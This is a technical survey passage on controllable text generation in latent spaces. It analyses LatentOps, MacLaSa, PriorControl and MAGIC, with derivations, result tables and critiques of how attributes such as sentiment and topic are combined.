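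*C³TG* works on finished texts rather than latent vectors. Its energy function penalizes unwanted changes to related attributes, with weights based on correlations measured in experiments. This can reduce side effects, but a general correlation isn't enough to determine whether a particular vector decodes into text with a given combination of attributes.

### When two classifiers want opposite things

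The flow always moves towards lower energy, but the lowest point may satisfy nobody. In one dimension, let the first classifier want z above 2 and the second want z below −2:

p₁(z) = 1/(1 + e^−(z−2)) and p₂(z) = 1/(1 + e^(z+2))

With equal weights, the downhill force on z is (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂), or p₂ − p₁, which is zero only at z = 0, where the two probabilities are equal. Each classifier gives 0.12 there, and their product, about 0.014, is higher than at any other point. The flow therefore settles at a point that both classifiers reject. With MacLaSa's schedule, it may stop before reaching that point. Starting from z = 1, it gets only as far as z = 0.34.

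If the first classifier instead accepts z above −2 and the second accepts z below 2, the flow again stops at z = 0, but each classifier now gives a probability of 0.88 and the product is 0.78. A zero gradient therefore doesn't show that both attributes are satisfied. The energy distinguishes the two cases, since it is 4.25 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

Changing the weights can hide the conflict. If the first classifier in the original example has twice the weight of the second, the flow comes to rest at z = 2.03. The first probability rises to 0.51 and the second falls to 0.02. Their average rises from 0.12 to 0.26, but their product falls from 0.014 to 0.009. Someone who tuned the weights to raise the average would therefore end up with one attribute and almost none of the other. Ding and colleagues tuned MacLaSa's weights by hand to balance the attributes, but they measured joint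 success, which doesn't improve when one attribute is gained at the other's expense.

### LatentOps on restaurant reviews

Liu and colleagues tested combinations of sentiment, tense and formality on Yelp reviews, with 150 sentences per combination. They compared LatentOps with PPLM and FUDGE. FUDGE is a weighted-decoding method whose classifier predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. For reference, they fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each combination on automatically labelled data.

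| Method | Sentiment | Tense | Formality | Geometric mean | Perplexity | Seconds per 150 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentOps | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.937 | 25.8 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.919 | 10.3 | – |
| PPLM | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.598 | 17.5 | 3,182 |
| FUDGE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.556 | 11.5 | 36.1 |

Joint success is the share of sentences that have all three attributes. The geometric mean doesn't measure it, but LatentOps's separate accuracies are high enough to narrow its range. LatentOps misses the individual attributes in 3%, 8% and 7% of its sentences, so joint success is at least 82% even if no sentence misses more than one. It is at most 92%, the accuracy for tense. For PPLM, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 56%.

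Measured by perplexity, the sentences are less fluent than those of the other methods, but their score is close to the 24.5 of human-written sentences in the same corpus. They are also more varied, while the fine-tuned model tended to produce short, formulaic reviews.

Liu and colleagues also used LatentOps to control keywords. They trained classifiers for 613 keywords and combined each keyword with two sentiments and three tenses, giving 3,678 combinations. Accuracy averaged 0.93 for keywords, 0.90 for sentiment and 0.93 for tense.

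Sequential editing was harder, and later edits partly undid earlier ones even though each attribute had its own classifier. When Liu and colleagues changed sentences to an informal style, 85% of the edited sentences were informal. That share fell to 75% after they made the sentences negative, and to 61% after they then changed the tense to present.

These combinations are an easy test of whether a method can find an overlap. Restaurant reviews include plenty of formal complaints and informal praise, in every tense, so the overlaps should be well populated. The result is good evidence that the flow can reach a populated region, but it provides little evidence about sparse ones.

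### What MacLaSa changes

Film reviews and news articles are a harder case, because their vectors can lie far apart. MacLaSa therefore takes the attributes into account while training the VAE, by adding the classification loss and the gap loss from intersection search to the usual loss. The encoder is BERT-base, the decoder is GPT-2 medium, and each latent vector has 128 numbers instead of 64. The energy and the flow are the same as in LatentOps.

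This approach is somewhat less flexible than LatentOps, which can add a classifier to a finished latent space. Ding and colleagues have to retrain the whole VAE when they introduce a new aspect or attribute.

They measured the share of texts that had both the requested sentiment and the requested topic. The columns below for positive and negative requests are averages over the four topics, calculated from their detailed results.

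| Method | Joint success | Positive requests | Negative requests | Perplexity | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLaSa | 59.2% | 76.7% | 42.7% | 28.2 | 0.10 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 53.0% | 60.8% | 45.2% | 52.6 | 0.59 |
| Mix&Match | 50.2% | 55.7% | 44.6% | 68.7 | 164.60 |
| Intersection search | 49.8% | 63.7% | 35.9% | 12.5 | 0.04 |
| LatentOps | 44.4% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 26.1 | 0.10 |
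| PPLM | 18.1% | 31.0% | 5.3% | 25.6 | 40.56 |

MacLaSa achieves a joint success rate of 59.18%, compared with 53.02% for Contrastive Prefix, the best baseline. Four human raters also gave it the highest score for attribute relevance, 3.54 out of 5, with intersection search second at 2.67. MacLaSa is about six times as fast as Contrastive Prefix but slower than intersection search. Intersection search has low perplexity, but it produces repetitive text, such as a series of sentences that call one thing after another "bad".

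MacLaSa's whole lead comes from positive requests. On negative ones, Contrastive Prefix and Mix&Match do slightly better. All eight methods score higher on positive requests than on negative ones, so the sentiment classifier, which was trained on film reviews, may label news as positive too often. Another reason for caution is that Lorandi and Belz retested 12 systems and found that most did worse than their original papers had reported, though the 12 did not include LatentOps or MacLaSa.

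Removing the gap loss lowers joint success to 51.2%, and removing the classification loss lowers it to 47.5%. Without the classification loss, the standard deviation between runs is 12.7 points, so training sometimes works and sometimes fails badly.

Ding and colleagues also kept the VAE fixed and changed only the sampler:

| Sampler | Joint success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector from the GAN | 13.24% | 32.28 |
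| Langevin dynamics | 26.93% | 6.70 |
| Flow, starting from the GAN | 58.22% | 26.86 |
| Flow, starting from the Gaussian | 37.82% | 36.93 |

The random sampler's score is at chance level. If the scoring classifiers assign every text one of two sentiments and one of four topics, each text matches exactly one of the eight combinations, so a method that ignores the request averages 12.5%. Compared with chance, the flow has a large effect, while PPLM's 18.1% is barely higher.

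### Does pulling the centres together create an overlap?

Two aspects can share a centre without any overlap between their attributes, as in the previous section's two-dimensional example, and this can happen in many more ways in 128 dimensions.

Even when the clouds for two attributes mix, they may overlap only geometrically. If the encoder places cheerful film reviews and neutral match reports in the same small region, the decoder might be able to write either kind of text from there but not a cheerful match report. It can combine the two attributes only if it has learned to express them together, either from unlabelled examples in the data or by generalising from related texts.

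The results for individual combinations suggest that MacLaSa has both kinds of overlap. Joint success is 87.9% for positive sports news but 31.4% for negative business news. The gap loss can't explain this range, because it pulls together one sentiment centre and one topic centre, which all eight combinations share. The combinations differ in where their individual attributes lie around those centres, how well the decoder can express each combination, and how the scoring classifiers judge it.

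Some of the overlap is clearly real. When prompted for negative sports text, MacLaSa generated a sentence saying "there is little hope" that a university's team would keep its place in the top ten, which is both negative and about sport. The 8-point drop when the gap loss is removed also suggests that pulling the centres together helps. It may do so by bringing news vectors into the region where the sentiment classifier has training data, making its gradients more reliable. That would improve the search without creating new combinations.

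Ding and colleagues also offer as evidence t-SNE plots in which the sentiment and topic centres lie close together. The technique is designed to preserve which points are neighbours, but it can distort the distances between clusters. A more direct test would encode texts that people have labelled as negative business news, check whether their vectors fall where both classifiers are confident, and then decode vectors from that region to see whether the resulting text has both attributes.

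### Latent diffusion since 2024

Newer models correct the premise about noise levels by learning what the derivation had assumed. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to propose a latent vector that steers an ordinary language model. Controlling a new attribute requires only a logistic regression, a classifier about as simple as the ones in the one-dimensional example.

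*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two parts in a single model called STAR-LDM. The model reads the opening of a text, then pauses to refine pure noise into a vector of 768 numbers in about 50 steps. This vector represents the meaning of the planned continuation and guides GPT-2 large as it writes the text. STAR-LDM was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, far more than the review and news datasets used to train LatentOps and MacLaSa.

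STAR-LDM makes neither of these doubtful assumptions. A network learns the gradient of the latent distribution at every noise level, so the vectors don't have to follow a Gaussian. The attribute classifier takes the noise level as an input and trains on vectors at different noise levels, so it can learn that a very noisy vector contains little information about sentiment. The equation also keeps the prior term, which should stop the classifier from moving the vector far from real texts. For attributes such as sentiment and toxicity, Lovelace and colleagues report a better trade-off between fluency and control than specialised methods achieve.

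Combining several attributes brings back a version of the independence problem. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the gradients of two diffusion models gives the gradient for their combination only when there is no noise, because adding noise to a product of two distributions gives a different result from multiplying two noisy distributions. The same goes for classifiers. In the conflict example, suppose the two attributes are independent given the clean vector. Once noise has hidden the vector completely, each attribute has a probability of 0.155, and the product is 0.024. The true probability of both is 0.013, because a vector that makes one attribute more likely makes the other less likely.

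So accurate classifiers for single attributes can still guide the vector wrongly when a method adds them up. Du and colleagues correct this by taking extra random steps at each noise level, which let the sample settle before the noise decreases. They tested this on images and simple two-dimensional data. For text, one could instead train a classifier on whole combinations of attributes at every noise level, but that needs jointly labelled examples, which are missing.

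Other work focuses on the latent space itself. *TextLDM* (2026) trains a text VAE, freezes its encoder and then trains a diffusion model that generates all the vectors of a passage at once, with one vector per position rather than one for the whole text. It can strengthen the influence of the preceding text, but it doesn't condition on a set of attributes. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains the diffusion model and the latent space jointly. Such models could give the flow a better space to move in, but that wouldn't remove a conflict like the one at z = 0 unless the decoder can write texts that have both attributes.

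## Mapping attribute distributions to Gaussians

LatentOps and MacLaSa assume that latent vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. A normalizing flow can bring them closer to this by invertibly mapping the irregular latent space to one where the distributions are nearly Gaussian. PriorControl, the method from *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, uses one such map to give each attribute its own Gaussian. It averages attributes in the new space, called the prior space, and maps the result back to the original latent space.

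### How a normalizing flow works

A flow consists of a simple distribution and an invertible, differentiable map. Let F take a latent vector x to a vector z = F(x) with the same number of coordinates, and let π be the density of z. The density of x is then

p(x) = π(F(x)) · |det J(x)|

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of all partial derivatives of F at x. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much F expands a tiny volume around x (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*). If F doubles that volume, the same probability fills twice the space, so the density at z is half the density at x.

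For example, a one-dimensional latent space that contains only positive numbers could use F(x) = ln x. The derivative is 1/x, so if z = ln x follows a standard Gaussian, x has density π(ln x)/x. This density is lopsided, with half its probability between 0 and 1 and a long tail to the right, and the logarithm turns it into a symmetric bell curve.

Real flows chain many simple layers, and the determinants of the layers multiply. A common type, the coupling layer, leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how far to shift and stretch the others. Inverting it is easy, because the unchanged coordinates are still there to compute the same amounts again. Training minimises

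−Σ [ log π(F(x)) + log |det J(x)| ]

over the training vectors. With the first term alone, the best map would squeeze every vector onto the peak of the Gaussian. The second term prevents this, since squeezing makes the determinant small.

### One map for eight attributes

PriorControl reuses the latent space, prefix network and GPT-2 decoder from intersection search and trains only the flow, which took about nine hours on one GPU. All eight attributes share the map F, but each has its own Gaussian π(z | a), with a learned centre μₐ and a separate width for each of the 768 coordinates. Each text has one label, so it contributes to only that attribute's Gaussian.

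In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) had already used a shared flow with one Gaussian per class, but to classify texts and images rather than to generate text with chosen attributes. They saw it as an advantage that the boundary between two classes, where both are equally dense, falls in a region with little data. This helps a classifier, but generating text that combines attributes means sampling near such a boundary.

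To generate text, PriorControl draws a point zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ for each wanted attribute, where σᵢ holds the attribute's widths and εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ. It takes a weighted average of the points, applies the inverse of F and turns the resulting latent vector into a prefix.

The logarithm example shows why averaging can work better in the prior space. Suppose attributes A and B are Gaussians in the prior space with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 2. Their averages in the latent space are 1.65 and 12.2. The midpoint of these is 6.9, where B is about 6.5 times as dense as A. Averaging the centres in the prior space gives z = 1, which maps back to x = 2.72. Both attributes are equally dense there, and A is ten times as dense as at 6.9.

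The same seems to hold in practice. With averaging, PriorControl reached an average relevance of 89.9%, compared with 75.5% in the original latent space. Some of that gain may come from tuning the weights for the new method.

### What the three properties guarantee

The PriorControl paper derives three properties to show that control in the prior space carries over to the latent space. All three follow because the attributes share one map, so at any given point the same factor |det J(x)| multiplies every attribute's density.

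PriorControl counts a point as having an attribute if it lies in the attribute's support, the region where the attribute's density is above zero. The inverse map preserves attributes in this sense, since it takes every such point to the attribute's support in the latent space. But a Gaussian's density is above zero everywhere, so every point counts as having every attribute, including both positive and negative.

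More usefully, the map is guaranteed to preserve probability. If a region of the prior space holds 95% of an attribute's distribution, the matching region of the latent space also holds 95%. Applying the inverse map to samples from π(z | a) therefore gives samples from the model's latent distribution p(x | a). That distribution may still differ from the distribution of real texts, and sometimes an exact match is impossible. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) explains that a continuous map with a continuous inverse preserves topology, so it can't turn one connected piece into two. If the isolated cluster of World texts is really separate from the main cloud, the flow has to put some probability in the gap between them.

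Intersection invertibility means that points where several attributes are equally dense in the prior space map to points where they are equally dense in the latent space. This is true, but it doesn't show that the attributes overlap, because the densities may all be negligible at those points. Two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 with centres 20 apart are equally dense at the midpoint, where each has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. For three attributes in 768 dimensions, the equal-density surface normally has 766 dimensions and extends to infinity, so most of it is far from every centre.

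Inequality maintenance is the most useful of the three. If positive is denser than negative at z, it is also denser at the matching x, and by the same ratio. When PriorControl moved from the negative centre to the positive one in ten steps, the share of negative texts fell at every step, from 99.2% to 13.7%, but halfway between the centres 66.4% of the texts were still negative. The text can be mostly negative even where the fitted densities are nearly balanced, perhaps because the decoder itself is biased. Liu and colleagues, who use the same GPT-2 decoder in their work on counterfactual augmentation, attribute a similar tilt towards negative text to its pretraining.

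The map can change which of two points has the higher density. In the logarithm example, attribute A is denser at z = 0 than at z = −1, but in the latent space it is denser at x = 0.37, which corresponds to z = −1, than at x = 1, which corresponds to z = 0. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a suitable invertible map can reverse almost any such ranking. The densest point for a combination of attributes therefore depends on the map as well as on the texts.

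### Round Gaussians and empty centres

Averaging centres works best when the Gaussians are isotropic, meaning equally wide in every direction. The PriorControl paper restricts its Gaussians to diagonal covariance matrices and argues that this makes them approximately isotropic. However, a diagonal matrix only removes correlations between coordinates, and the widths can still differ from one coordinate to another. The paper's own counterexample has one Gaussian centred at (0, 0) with widths 1.3 and 0.9, and another at (1, 1) with widths 0.8 and 1.5. The point where the lower of the two densities is highest is near (0.73, 0.26), well off the line between the centres. The loss is small in this example because the best point on the line is only about 5% less dense.

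The measured widths are the better argument. They range from 0.73 to 0.89 across all attributes and coordinates, and within each attribute their standard deviation is below 0.02. The fitted Gaussians are therefore nearly round, although the method doesn't require them to be.

According to the published distances, the positive and business centres differ by 0.131 per coordinate on average, so they are at least 3.6 apart in 768 dimensions, or about 4.6 widths. The two Gaussians therefore have an estimated overlap coefficient of roughly 2% at most. This fits the paper's remark that the density is relatively small where attributes combine, which is one reason it gives for combinations being harder than single attributes.

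"Small" here means small compared with the peak. If the mapped vectors follow the fitted Gaussian, a typical text lies about 22 from its attribute's centre, because small deviations in 768 coordinates add up. The midpoint between positive and business is less than 3.5 from either centre. Both attributes therefore have a much higher density at the midpoint than at almost any real text, even though their distributions barely overlap. Finding that both densities are high at the meeting point is no better evidence of a shared region than finding that they are equal there.

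*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes the same problem for interpolation. In many dimensions, a straight line between two samples passes through places where samples almost never fall. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) proposes rescaling averages so that they have the same distribution as ordinary samples. PriorControl does the opposite and deliberately samples close to the centres.

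### Sampling width and variety

The parameter λ controls how far samples spread. At λ = 1 they follow the fitted Gaussian, and at λ = 0 they all sit at its centre. For single-attribute control of sentiment, the results were:

| λ | Positive texts when requested | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78.7% | 85.0 | 64.9 |
| 0.6 | 94.3% | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 40.3 | 58.2 |
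| 0.0 | 99.9% | 34.3 | 49.9 |

Distinctness measures how rarely the texts repeat words and short phrases. A smaller λ improves control and fluency but reduces variety. Requests for negative text succeeded at least 99% of the time at every setting.

The PriorControl paper explains the gain in control as less interference from the opposite attribute. Its example uses two one-dimensional Gaussians 1.5 standard deviations apart. A sample from one has a higher density under its own Gaussian than under the other 77% of the time at λ = 1 and 89% at λ = 0.6. But the fitted sentiment centres are at least 6.8 standard deviations apart, so the figure should be above 99.9% even at λ = 1. Interference between the fitted Gaussians can't explain a success rate of 78.7%. More likely, the flow fits the outer regions poorly, or the decoder handles vectors from there less reliably.

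### Searching for balanced density

PriorControl also has a version that replaces plain averaging with constrained optimisation. With weights αᵢ that add up to 1, it looks for the point z that maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ log π(z | aᵢ), subject to π(z | aᵢ) = π(z | aⱼ) for every pair of attributes

The search starts from an averaged sample and follows a differential equation adapted from LatentOps. Each step raises the weighted log-densities. If one attribute's log-density exceeds another's by more than a tiny threshold, an extra term moves the point to reduce the difference.

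If the constraint held exactly, all the log-densities would be equal, so the weights would have no effect on their weighted average. In practice, the constraint is softer. With the published settings, the extra term amounts to moving 0.29 of weight from the denser attribute of a pair to the other, which may not be enough when the weights are very uneven.

For round Gaussians of equal width, the weighted sum without the constraint is highest at the weighted average of the centres. Optimisation therefore leads to the same point as averaging but removes the random spread. With the published settings, it shrinks a sample's initial distance from that point by a factor of about 3,000, so nearly all texts for a combination of attributes start from almost the same latent vector.

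The scores fit this account:

| Method | Average relevance | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 28.4 | 49.5 |
| PriorControl, averaging | 89.9 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 94.3 | 34.7 | 55.5 |
| PriorControl, optimisation without the constraint | 91.8 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 95.5 | 29.9 | 52.1 |
| PriorControl, constrained optimisation | 92.2 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 94.9 | 29.6 | 51.6 |

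Most of the improvement comes before the constraint is added. The constraint raises sentiment by 2.8 points and lowers topic by 0.8. Optimisation makes the texts more fluent and less varied, as does a smaller λ.

### Where the gains come from

Combining attributes still lowers accuracy. The PriorControl paper reports that moving from one attribute to several reduces every method's scores by at least 6.3% for sentiment and 5.1% for topic. The topic figure isn't quite right, because LatentOps fell only 2.6%, from 69.4 to 67.6. PriorControl with averaging fell from 97.1 to 88.0 on sentiment and from 95.9 to 87.4 on topic, even though it used a smaller λ for combinations.

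Averages over the four topics show an uneven pattern:

| Requests | Score | Intersection search | PriorControl, averaging | PriorControl, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Sentiment | 85.3 | 95.5 | 98.4 |
| Negative | Topic | 86.6 | 93.3 | 98.4 |
| Positive | Sentiment | 88.1 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Positive | Topic | 83.1 | 81.5 | 80.4 |

PriorControl's whole lead on sentiment and topic comes from requests for negative text. Its largest deficit is in positive business news, where the constrained version scores 74.2% on sentiment and 73.1% on topic, compared with 87.6% and 91.7% for intersection search. A Gaussian fitted to thousands of texts may smooth away the rare ones that the search retrieves.

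The distance between centres didn't predict this failure. The business centre is closer to the positive centre than to the negative one, with average gaps of 0.131 and 0.176 per coordinate, yet negative business news scores about 97% on both measures. The PriorControl paper suggests that the flow may fit the business texts poorly.

Hand-tuning also affects the scores. PriorControl's weights and λ vary by attribute combination and are chosen after up to ten trials for each. For positive, sports and non-toxic, the weights are 28:20:0.2. Non-toxicity, the easy part of the test, therefore contributes only 0.4% of the average, so PriorControl is in effect combining two attributes.

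In later tests, PriorControl was sensitive to its data. When Liu and colleagues made 70% of the news texts in every topic negative and 30% positive, its average relevance fell from 92.2% to 86.2%, and its topic score fell from 89.3% to 78.4%. In Zhong and colleagues' review benchmark, PriorControl got 73.9% of attributes right when training included every combination, compared with 85.5% for intersection search. This comparison probably understates PriorControl's performance, because Zhong and colleagues used a λ of 1 on three of the four datasets.

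When Zhong and colleagues left one attribute combination out of training, PriorControl's accuracy was 73.6% on the combinations it was trained on and 49.9% on the one left out.

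## Counterfactual vectors for rare attribute combinations

PriorControl loses accuracy when positive news is scarce, because it can only fit the texts it has. Liu and colleagues (2024) try to make up for the shortage with counterfactual augmentation, which adds artificial latent vectors. Their method, MAGIC, splits each text's vector into a topic part and a sentiment part. It then combines the topic part of a negative business report with the sentiment part of a positive text to get a vector for positive business news.

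### Topics that come with a mood

Two attributes are correlated if texts with one are unusually likely or unlikely to have the other. Business news is often gloomy, so a model that learns "business" from it also learns the language of losses and layoffs. Training a topic classifier does not discourage this, since gloomy words help it to recognise the topic. When someone asks for positive business news, the business part of the request makes the text more negative.

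A counterfactual here is the same text with one attribute reversed, such as a report on the same company with good news instead of bad. MAGIC's formal definition is looser, requiring only the same topic and the opposite sentiment, so the events and wording may change. During training, MAGIC constructs a vector for the counterfactual without writing its text.

### How MAGIC swaps the sentiment

The news articles have only topic labels, so Liu and colleagues label their sentiment with a classifier trained on 100,000 Yelp reviews. Two small networks then turn the encoder's output for text xᵢ into a topic part tᵢ and a sentiment part sᵢ. Their sum, zᵢ = tᵢ + sᵢ, is the latent vector, which becomes a prefix for GPT-2 as in intersection search.

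Any vector is the sum of two others, so the sum by itself separates nothing. Three losses are meant to do that:

- **The multi-task loss** requires one classifier to recognise the topic from tᵢ and another to recognise the sentiment from sᵢ.
- **The same-sentiment swap** replaces sᵢ with the sentiment part sⱼ of a text that has the same sentiment but a different topic. GPT-2 still has to reconstruct xᵢ from tᵢ + sⱼ.
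- **The opposite-sentiment swap** replaces sᵢ with the sentiment part sₖ of a text with the opposite sentiment. No text exists to reconstruct, so the loss compares vectors instead. It is max(0, d(tᵢ + sₖ, m) − 0.4), where d is a distance and m is the average vector of real texts with the topic of xᵢ and the sentiment of xₖ.

Liu and colleagues call the two swaps intervention losses. The same-sentiment swap makes the sentiment part general. Since sⱼ comes from a text about something else, it can't help reconstruct the details of xᵢ, so tᵢ has to carry them. But tᵢ can still contain sentiment, because xᵢ and xⱼ have the same sentiment. The opposite-sentiment swap penalises this. If the topic part of a gloomy report still contains gloom, adding a cheerful sentiment part won't bring the sum close to the real cheerful reports.

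MAGIC uses the counterfactual vectors during both training and generation. In training, it includes them with the real vectors in the classification and gap losses. If 70 of 100 articles are negative, reversing the sentiment of all 100 adds 70 positive vectors and 30 negative ones, which leaves 100 of each. MAGIC also resamples the data so that each article it draws is paired with another on the same topic with the opposite sentiment.

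During generation, a target-guided step makes additional vectors for the requested combination. For positive business news, for example, it adds positive sentiment parts to the topic parts of business articles. Intersection search then looks for neighbours in the enlarged set.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested MAGIC on the same 7:3 split of negative and positive news that hurt PriorControl's performance. Their balanced condition reuses the training sample of Gu and colleagues, which has equal numbers of texts per topic but not necessarily equal numbers of positive and negative texts within each topic.

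| Training news | Method | Average relevance | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:3 | MAGIC | 92.6 | 94.5 | 88.5 | 43.4 |
| 7:3 | PriorControl | 86.2 | 88.1 | 78.4 | 34.1 |
| 7:3 | Intersection search | 83.8 | 91.2 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
| Balanced | MAGIC | 92.9 | 94.2 | 89.4 | 55.3 |
| Balanced | PriorControl | 92.2 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 29.6 |
| Balanced | Intersection search | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 28.4 |

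Unlike PriorControl, MAGIC barely suffers from the imbalance. In the balanced condition, MAGIC's lead over PriorControl shrinks to 0.7 points, and its perplexity is nearly twice as high. Liu and colleagues suggest that separating the parts may push the aspects further apart in latent space. However, human raters hardly noticed a loss of fluency, giving MAGIC 3.58 out of 5 and PriorControl 3.61.

The 7:3 split is a narrow test of attribute correlation. Because every topic has the same split, knowing an article's topic gives no information about its sentiment. In real news, the balance differs between topics, and a model can learn that World articles are more negative than science articles. The experiment mainly tests what happens when positive news is less common overall, and it isn't very rare here, since 750 of the 2,500 articles in each topic are positive.

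The classifier scores may also favor MAGIC, because the classifier that labels its training data and the one that scores its output are both DeBERTa models trained on Yelp reviews. MAGIC may therefore partly learn what the scorer labels as positive. This can't fully explain its lead in the 7:3 condition, because human raters also gave it a higher sentiment score there, 3.89 against 3.21.

The ablations, all from the 7:3 condition, show which components matter:

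| Version | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 92.6 |
| No counterfactual vectors in training | 90.5 |
| No counterfactual vectors in training and no resampling | 88.5 |
| No multi-task loss | 91.3 |
| No same-sentiment swap | 84.6 |
| No opposite-sentiment swap | 83.0 |
| No added vectors at generation | 86.9 |
| Equal numbers of vectors per combination at generation | 87.8 |

The vectors added at generation contribute 5.7 points, and those added in training contribute 2.1. Without the generation step, MAGIC is less than a point ahead of PriorControl. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving intersection search more vectors with the right attribute combination, and less from a better-balanced latent space. The swaps matter so much because both training and generation use the vectors they produce.

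The combinations that motivated the method are still the weakest. Each cell below gives the sentiment score, then the topic score, for a positive, non-toxic request. The last column shows results for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, which Liu and colleagues prompted with separate examples of each attribute.

| Topic | PriorControl, 7:3 | MAGIC, 7:3 | MAGIC, balanced | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
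| World | 79.3 / 63.3 | 83.8 / 69.7 | 95.8 / 71.8 | 99.9 / 54.6 |
| Sports | 72.0 / 76.2 | 88.6 / 97.1 | 85.2 / 96.5 | 99.7 / 94.9 |
| Business | 76.4 / 42.1 | 86.9 / 64.8 | 84.0 / 68.0 | 99.9 / 70.5 |
| Science and technology | 95.4 / 95.2 | 99.9 / 92.0 | 98.6 / 94.4 | 99.9 / 98.9 |

MAGIC does much better than PriorControl on positive business news in the 7:3 condition. In the balanced condition, though, its topic score is 68.0%, well below the 91.7% of plain intersection search, and its sentiment score is slightly lower too. GPT-3.5 works quite differently from MAGIC but also has its lowest topic scores on World and business. Liu and colleagues attribute these low scores to the small number of examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. The topic classifier could also be at fault if it has learned to associate World and business articles with bad news.

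### How cleanly the parts separate

If the sentiment part contained only sentiment, replacing it with one from an article on another topic wouldn't affect the topic of the output. Liu and colleagues tried every pair of topics and measured how often the text kept its original topic:

| Topic part from | Own sentiment part | From World | From Sports | From Business | From Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
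| World | 90.7 | – | 89.2 | 74.9 | 86.1 |
| Sports | 98.7 | 97.9 | – | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Business | 87.8 | 84.3 | 84.6 | – | 86.3 |
| Science and technology | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.4 | – |

Most of the losses are small, but a sentiment part from a business article lowers the World score by almost 16 points, evidently because it still contains some business content.

In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the sentiment part and took the topic part from a text with the opposite sentiment. When the sentiment part was positive, the output was positive in 60.6% of cases, compared with 67.5% when both parts came from the same text. Without the opposite-sentiment swap in training, the 60.6% figure fell to 20.7%. The output then mostly followed the sentiment of the topic part, which this loss is supposed to prevent.

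### Rare is not the same as absent

The opposite-sentiment swap needs real examples. MAGIC computes m for positive business news by averaging the vectors of the positive business articles. If there are none, the average is zero divided by zero, so the loss is undefined. Resampling also fails, because there are no articles to draw.

With only a few examples, the loss can still be computed, but its target is unreliable. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an average of 750 vectors has about a ninth of the error of an average of ten. In such a small sample, a few articles mislabelled by the sentiment classifier could also move the target a long way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC needs a lot of training data and that errors in the extra classifier may harm the separation. Their method therefore addresses combinations that are effectively empty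 because they are rare, but only if there are enough examples to estimate where they belong.

One could leave out the undefined loss for an absent combination and still form a vector for it by adding, for example, a business topic part to a positive sentiment part. This sum always exists, but training would not have tested whether GPT-2 writes positive business news from it, so whether it works would depend on whether the attributes really combine by addition.

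### When attributes add

Theory gives some conditions under which addition can produce an unseen combination. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders that turn each part of a latent vector into its own image and then add the images. In its example, a model trains on pictures of two balls, but never on one in which both are high. The model can still generate a picture with both balls high, because each ball's contribution to the image is the same wherever the other ball is.

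MAGIC adds the parts before decoding, which is a much weaker condition. The sum then passes through a learned network and GPT-2, where sentiment and topic can interact in any way. A transformation after the addition is allowed only if it is invertible and known in advance, so the theorem gives no guarantee for MAGIC.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, make a different assumption, that the energies of the attributes add, as they do in LatentOps. An unseen combination then follows from three seen ones:

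p(x | cheerful business) ∝ p(x | gloomy business) · p(x | cheerful film) / p(x | gloomy film)

The division removes "gloomy" and "film", which leaves "business" and "cheerful". Suppose that texts contain one of four phrases with these probabilities:

| Phrase | Gloomy business | Cheerful film | Gloomy film | Cheerful business, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Profits rose" | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
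| "Profits fell" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| "Great acting" | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| "Dull acting" | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The formula assigns most of the probability in cheerful business news to "Profits rose", although that phrase is uncommon in all three sources. This works only because film reviews sometimes mention profits; otherwise, the first row would contain 0/0. Mahajan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every input has a positive density under every combination. With real film reviews and news articles, the ratio would often depend on phrases that are rare in one of the datasets.

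Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the seen combinations determine an unseen one only if it can be written as a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. With two sentiments and four topics, five well-chosen combinations determine all eight, for instance negative texts on every topic and positive texts on one. If each topic appears with only one sentiment, no missing combination can be written this way. Their experiments test classifiers, and they leave generative models based on the theory to future work.

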